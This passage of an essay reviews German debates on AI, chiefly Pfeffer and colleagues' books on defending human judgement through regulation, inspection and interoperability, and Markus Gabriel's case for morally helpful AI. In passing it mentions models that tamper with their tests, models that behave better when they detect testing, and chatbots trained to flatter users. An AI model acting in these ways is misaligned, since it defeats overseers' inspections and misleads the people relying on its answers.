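Such systems may arrive well before 2045. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), a forecasting group, writes in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which would be an early stage of the process Good described.

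One laboratory is a narrow basis for a forecast, and the forecasts have changed considerably. Previously, even the author who expected such an AI researcher soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. But Pfeffer's argument against inevitability does not apply to this forecast, because the group gives probabilities and, by making an exception for a deliberate slowdown, accepts that people can still choose differently.

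Schubert (2026), in *Kritische Theorie und künstliche Intelligenz*, criticises thinkers who dismiss Kurzweil's singularity because they think AI is not really intelligent. He traces their argument to René Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never reply sensibly to whatever people said to it. Descartes added that a machine might do some things better than we do but would fail at others, because it would need a separate mechanism for each. Today's chatbots answer most questions sensibly, and a single model handles many tasks. Schubert also draws on Hegel to answer the complaint that AI relies on mere training, arguing that human intelligence also depends heavily on habit and practice.

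This criticism applies only partly to Pfeffer. He and his co-authors deny that machines can be intelligent in the strict sense, but they do not rule out an AI more powerful than human beings. Schubert himself thinks an AI takeover is "not unlikely". He fears that people will lose the ability to think because they leave it to machines, not that a server in a bunker will plot to rule the world. Pfeffer and his co-authors fear the same, so one can share this worry without accepting their view of intelligence. In Christiano's scenario, however, people could lose control even if they still thought as well as ever.

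In their 2026 book, Pfeffer and colleagues answer such fears by pointing to the people who own the systems. They argue that an AI dictatorship needs no superintelligence, only an alliance of very rich companies with very powerful states. They describe the control problem as "currently, at its core, a political problem".

This changes the question from whether anyone will be able to control future systems, which is Christiano's worry, to who controls the present ones, which is the book's concern. Both worries can be right, and the book says that the technical problem of control remains unsolved. As a claim about priorities, the reply was more convincing when superior machines seemed remote. The book says we were "still a long way" from them, which is hard to maintain if the AI Futures Project is even roughly right.

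Ownership still matters to Christiano's problem because a company racing its rivals has a motive to build systems before it knows how to control them. But a public body that trained the same model in the same way could also produce one that tampers with its tests.

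## The call to defend human judgement, and how it was received

According to Dietz's description of the 2021 book, only critical thinking "by people for a human world" helps against a takeover by digital corporations. Pfeffer urges anyone who uses AI not to do so without human thought, and he warns citizens against passivity.

Using AI with human thought could mean thinking before using it or thinking before acting on its results. Suppose a welfare office buys software that estimates which applicants are cheating. Before using it, officials could ask whether a statistical score is a good enough reason to suspect anyone. Once it is in use, they could read a person's file before stopping their payments. An official who clicks "confirm" 200 times a day does neither, despite being formally in charge.

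Even a conscientious official can't look inside the software or choose who supplies it. Changing that takes laws and public money, so Pfeffer also appeals to citizens.

### Does the politics depend on the philosophy?

Pfeffer seems to draw his political conclusion from his view of thinking. On this reading, he holds that machines cannot judge a case or take responsibility for the judgement. Decisions about people's rights require both, so a person has to make them. Since the companies that sell the machines profit when software replaces that person, he concludes that the law has to protect that person's role.

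To justify defending human judgement, Pfeffer needs both the claim that machines don't think and the claim that AI gives its owners power over other people. The first is not enough by itself, because pocket calculators don't think either and nobody wants a law against them.

Most of the political demand doesn't depend on the claim that machines don't think. Even if machines did think, and judged better than any court, we would still not let a company appoint judges whom nobody could remove and whose rulings nobody could appeal. And a machine that only simulates thinking can still give somebody enormous power, as Pfeffer and colleagues accept.

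Two demands in their 2026 book look more closely tied to the philosophy: that AI never become a legal person, and that no human being ever be subject to a machine's decision. But companies are already legal persons, and the law doesn't require them to have minds, so legal personhood doesn't depend on thinking. A more practical reason to deny AI legal personhood is that a manufacturer could otherwise shift liability onto an AI that owns nothing.

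The ban on machine decisions rests on the need for a person to be accountable for decisions. A woman whose asylum claim fails should be able to demand reasons from an official whom a court can overrule, even if a program would have understood her case perfectly. But the ban goes too far if it allows no exceptions, since drivers already obey a machine when they stop at an automatic traffic light.

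### From ethics codes to binding law

In 2020, the year before Pfeffer's book came out, he and Nemitz argued that the big technology companies had encouraged a debate about AI ethics which delayed legislation. They thought a Hippocratic oath for engineers would be good but not enough. A company pays no fine for breaking its own code of ethics and may lose business to a less scrupulous rival if it keeps the code, whereas a law binds both companies.

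They decided what needs a law by applying a German constitutional principle that parliament itself must settle whatever is essential, above all for basic rights. For example, parliament would have to decide whether the police may use face recognition at railway stations, but not what tone a chatbot's greeting should have. They also held that what is unlawful for humans cannot be lawful for AI, so an employer who may not reject applicants for their religion may not buy software that does so.

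Pfeffer defends journalism as part of the same programme, because citizens can hardly judge a policy without shared facts about it. By 2026 he and his colleagues saw chatbots as a new threat to the press, because chatbots answer questions directly and usually without giving sources. According to an analysis they cite, visits to news sites from Google fell by around 25 per cent worldwide within a year. They want platforms to be liable for the content they distribute, as news organisations are.

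The 2026 programme is broader and more European. Pfeffer and colleagues want the EU to enforce its existing laws regardless of how Donald Trump reacts. They want competition authorities to step in before a company becomes dominant. Under current law, authorities generally have to wait until a dominant company abuses its position. They also want "digital sovereignty", meaning Europe should rely on its own data centres, open-source software and many small providers.

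One project they recommend for EU funding is See.EU, a news platform developed by the think tank that Pfeffer founded. A footnote discloses the connection. The European Parliament also helped pay for the book.

Pfeffer also urges readers to use Signal instead of WhatsApp, press for open-source software at work and ask parties about their digital policy before voting. Much of this advice affects who gets our data rather than whether we think, since someone can copy a bad answer from a European chatbot just as thoughtlessly as from an American one.

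### Inspection before sale

Pfeffer and colleagues want third parties to check AI before it goes on the market. They compare this with the rules for new cars, which an approved body must test before they go on European roads, and for houses, where even a small extension needs planning permission because it can affect the neighbours. Under the EU's AI Act, most developers of high-risk systems may do the required checks themselves, so outside inspection would be a real change.

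For example, an inspector testing software that sorts job applications might write 1,000 applications and submit each one twice, once under a German name and once under a Turkish one. If the software recommends 300 of the first set for an interview and only 200 of the second, the names almost certainly caused the difference. The developer then has to correct the fault and may not sell the software until it passes.

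This works because the software does one task and the inspector knows what to look for. A general language model can receive any question, so an inspector can only take samples. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. And an inspection before sale comes too late if a model does damage inside the company developing it.

The authors also want to test AI systems for "democratic compatibility", which nobody can measure the way they would measure a braking distance. Inspectors would have to decide whether, say, a personalised news feed informs voters or isolates them. Like Kant's doctor, they would know the rule but could still misapply it.

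### A duty to connect

Nemitz and Pfeffer proposed in 2020 that messengers and social networks be required to connect with one another. If one messenger has a million users and a new one has 1,000, someone who joins the new one can reach only 1,000 people, so she will probably choose the big one even if she likes it less. Her choice makes the big one even more attractive to the next person. If both services had to pass on each other's messages, she could reach all 1,001,000 people from either and choose the one that treats her data better.

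The EU's Digital Markets Act already obliges the largest messengers to connect with smaller rivals that ask for it. Pfeffer and colleagues think the act is too weak to break up existing concentrations of power, and they want similar duties in all essential parts of the digital economy. Their example is Nvidia, which dominates the market for chips used to train AI. Programs written with its CUDA software work perfectly only on Nvidia chips, so customers who have invested in them will buy Nvidia again. If the programs ran equally well on other chips, these customers could switch suppliers.

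Connecting services has drawbacks. Two messaging apps can exchange encrypted messages only if they use the same encryption method, and someone who chose a small service for its privacy may be writing to people whose provider records whom they talk to. Decentralisation also makes inspection harder, because five large developers are easier to monitor than 500 small ones.

### Gabriel's case for moral help from machines

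All these proposals treat human judgement as something to protect from AI. In 2018, Markus Gabriel thought computers were no more capable of thought than filing folders, but he now believes AI can improve human judgement. In an extract from his book *Ethische Intelligenz* ("Ethical Intelligence"), published in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, Gabriel (2026) argues that we can and should develop AI systems that make us morally better.

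Gabriel starts from the idea that ethics requires us to put our feelings into words, because we can't otherwise tell which impulses to follow and which to restrain. A couple who quarrel over the rubbish are usually also quarrelling about how they feel. We reveal such feelings in how we write, often without noticing, and AI systems are good at finding patterns in text. A chatbot might therefore show one partner that he gets angry whenever he feels ignored.

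Gabriel even writes that today's models "know" us better than all psychotherapists, pastors, neuroscientists and social scientists put together. He offers no test of this claim in the extract. Therapists also learn about patients by watching them, for example when a patient starts to cry.

Gabriel has also changed his mind about whether models think. Jelinek, in *Can AI Scale Ethics?*, reports that he used to argue that a model of thinking does not think, just as a map is not the territory it shows. He now replies that a model aircraft is still an aircraft, and that language models think without being conscious. But only some model aircraft fly, so the comparison shows only that a model can do what the original does, and not whether language models do. Gabriel was more tentative in a conversation with the novelist Daniel Kehlmann, reported in Das Goetheanum's *We Do Not Know*, where he suspected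 that "these things think" but left the question open.

His moral proposal doesn't depend on that verdict, since a diary can help people understand themselves even though it doesn't think. He is impatient with philosophers who draw lines that AI will supposedly never cross, and calls their efforts "desperate incantations". This criticism applies to Pfeffer's prediction about invention.

Gabriel has reservations about AI too. He argues that it does not automatically do good, as digital attacks on liberal democracy show, and that it can simulate a response but cannot take part in the touch, glances and bodily feeling of human relationships. He accuses the big companies of exploiting every legal grey area and paying the occasional fine without changing their ways, and he does not think regulation is unnecessary. According to Das Goetheanum, he told the Cologne audience that the outcome depends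 above all on who builds the systems, and Pfeffer would agree.

Bos (2026) reports on a debate in Cologne in *„Kant war ein Schwachkopf“* ("Kant was a moron"). According to the headline, Gabriel wants to leave moral questions to AI. This is a stronger claim than the one in the extract, where AI helps people to solve their moral problems.

### What Pfeffer could reply

In the conversation with Kehlmann, Gabriel defined intelligence as the ability to solve a given problem in a finite time, and inferred that AI makes us more intelligent if it helps us solve problems faster. Pfeffer could answer that a taxi gets a passenger to the station faster without making her a better runner. The comparison is a little unfair, because we credit people with solving sums they can only do on paper.

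To test whether using AI improves people's own judgement, one would have to see how they decide without it afterwards. For example, one group of trainee judges could practise with AI for a year and another without it, and then both could decide the same new cases unaided. Pfeffer and colleagues write that human capacity "may atrophy", but they cite no such comparison, and neither does Gabriel for his more hopeful view.

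Pfeffer has a stronger reply, based on how companies make money. Gabriel notes that chatbots keep making new offers so that we don't turn away. Pfeffer and colleagues add that companies train chatbots to flatter users, at least in their default settings. If the man in the quarrel asks whether he was right, a flattering chatbot will agree, and he will enjoy the conversation without learning anything about his own part in the quarrel.

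Gabriel's remedy is an "ethical capitalism" in which companies earn money by putting ethical insights into practice, with help from a publicly backed European investment centre. He would have to explain why an honest chatbot would outsell a flattering one. If it doesn't, only a rule that binds every provider will help, which was the argument made in 2020.

Perlentaucher's summary of press coverage, *Markus Gabriel* (2026), reports that Gabriel told *Die Welt* in March that AI is like a mirror, though a "still suboptimal" one. The summary describes his ethical capitalism as forcing us to be good. A Kantian has to object, because a borrower who keeps his promises only under compulsion is not acting autonomously.

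The two sides also disagree about whether ethics fits into a program. Gabriel calls for an ethics that people can translate into software. Pfeffer and colleagues answer that technical optimisation weighs everything up in a single criterion, whereas freedom, equality and other basic principles conflict, and no balance between them lasts. Suppose one policy scores 8 for freedom and 4 for equality, and another scores 5 and 8. If freedom counts for 70 per cent, the first policy wins:

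0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, against 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9

If both count equally, the second wins 6.5 to 6. A computer can do the sums, but somebody has to choose the weights, and in a democracy voters can change them at the next election.

This is a good argument against letting software settle such questions, but a much weaker one against using software to help people think about them. A chatbot could show a voter both calculations and prompt her to say which weighting she would defend. Pfeffer and his colleagues want AI to serve education and help citizens make informed decisions, so they have no reason to reject such a tool.

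### The German reception

A web search finds no reviews of *Menschliches Denken und Künstliche Intelligenz*. Newspaper archives or old radio programmes may contain some, but the book does not seem to have started a wider debate. The review and the prize listing that are easy to find are for *Prinzip Mensch*, the 2020 book.

The reviewer was G. Günter Voß, an emeritus professor of sociology at Chemnitz University of Technology. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und technologische Macht*, Voß (2021) calls the book an inspiring and very important manifesto. He likes its account of Silicon Valley's ideology and its practical proposals for regulation. But he finds that it lacks an original position and that AI remains marginal, even though it appears in the subtitle. He also complains that on important topics readers are sometimes left with only *Begriffsrauschen*, a noise of concepts.

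Voß also thought the philosophical passages sometimes read like an introductory course and added little to the political conclusions, which supports the view that those conclusions can be defended without the philosophy.

Voß thought the authors were wrong to pay so little attention to China's technology companies. He found them too kind to the EU's data protection law, which Nemitz had helped to create, and doubted that Europe could live up to their hopes. He also pointed out that they describe technology companies' power as almost inescapable, yet trust regulation to contain it. He thought the chapter on the public sphere revealed a journalist's ties to the interests of Germany's big media.

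The Friedrich Ebert Foundation also put Nemitz and Pfeffer's book on its 2021 list of especially recommended books for the prize "Das politische Buch" ("The Political Book"), which the publisher, Dietz, calls the shortlist. The foundation is close to the Social Democrats, whose tradition the publisher shares, so the recommendation came from a sympathetic source. The writer and film-maker Alexander Kluge called the book "ein großer Wurf" (a great achievement) in an endorsement on a sales page, not in a review.

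The German edition of the 2026 book appeared only in June. Dietz praises it as a passionate plea for human dignity, freedom and political responsibility, but it is not yet clear what independent critics think of it.

Gabriel's more hopeful book has easily found an audience. Besides the newspaper extract and the interviews, he had an evening at the Cologne philosophy festival on 8 June. phil.cologne's *Ethical Intelligence* (2026) announced it with the prospect of moral progress and long-term economic growth. He returned four days later for phil.cologne's *The Long Night of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He was already one of Germany's best-known philosophers, so the attention is little evidence of which of the two has the better argument.
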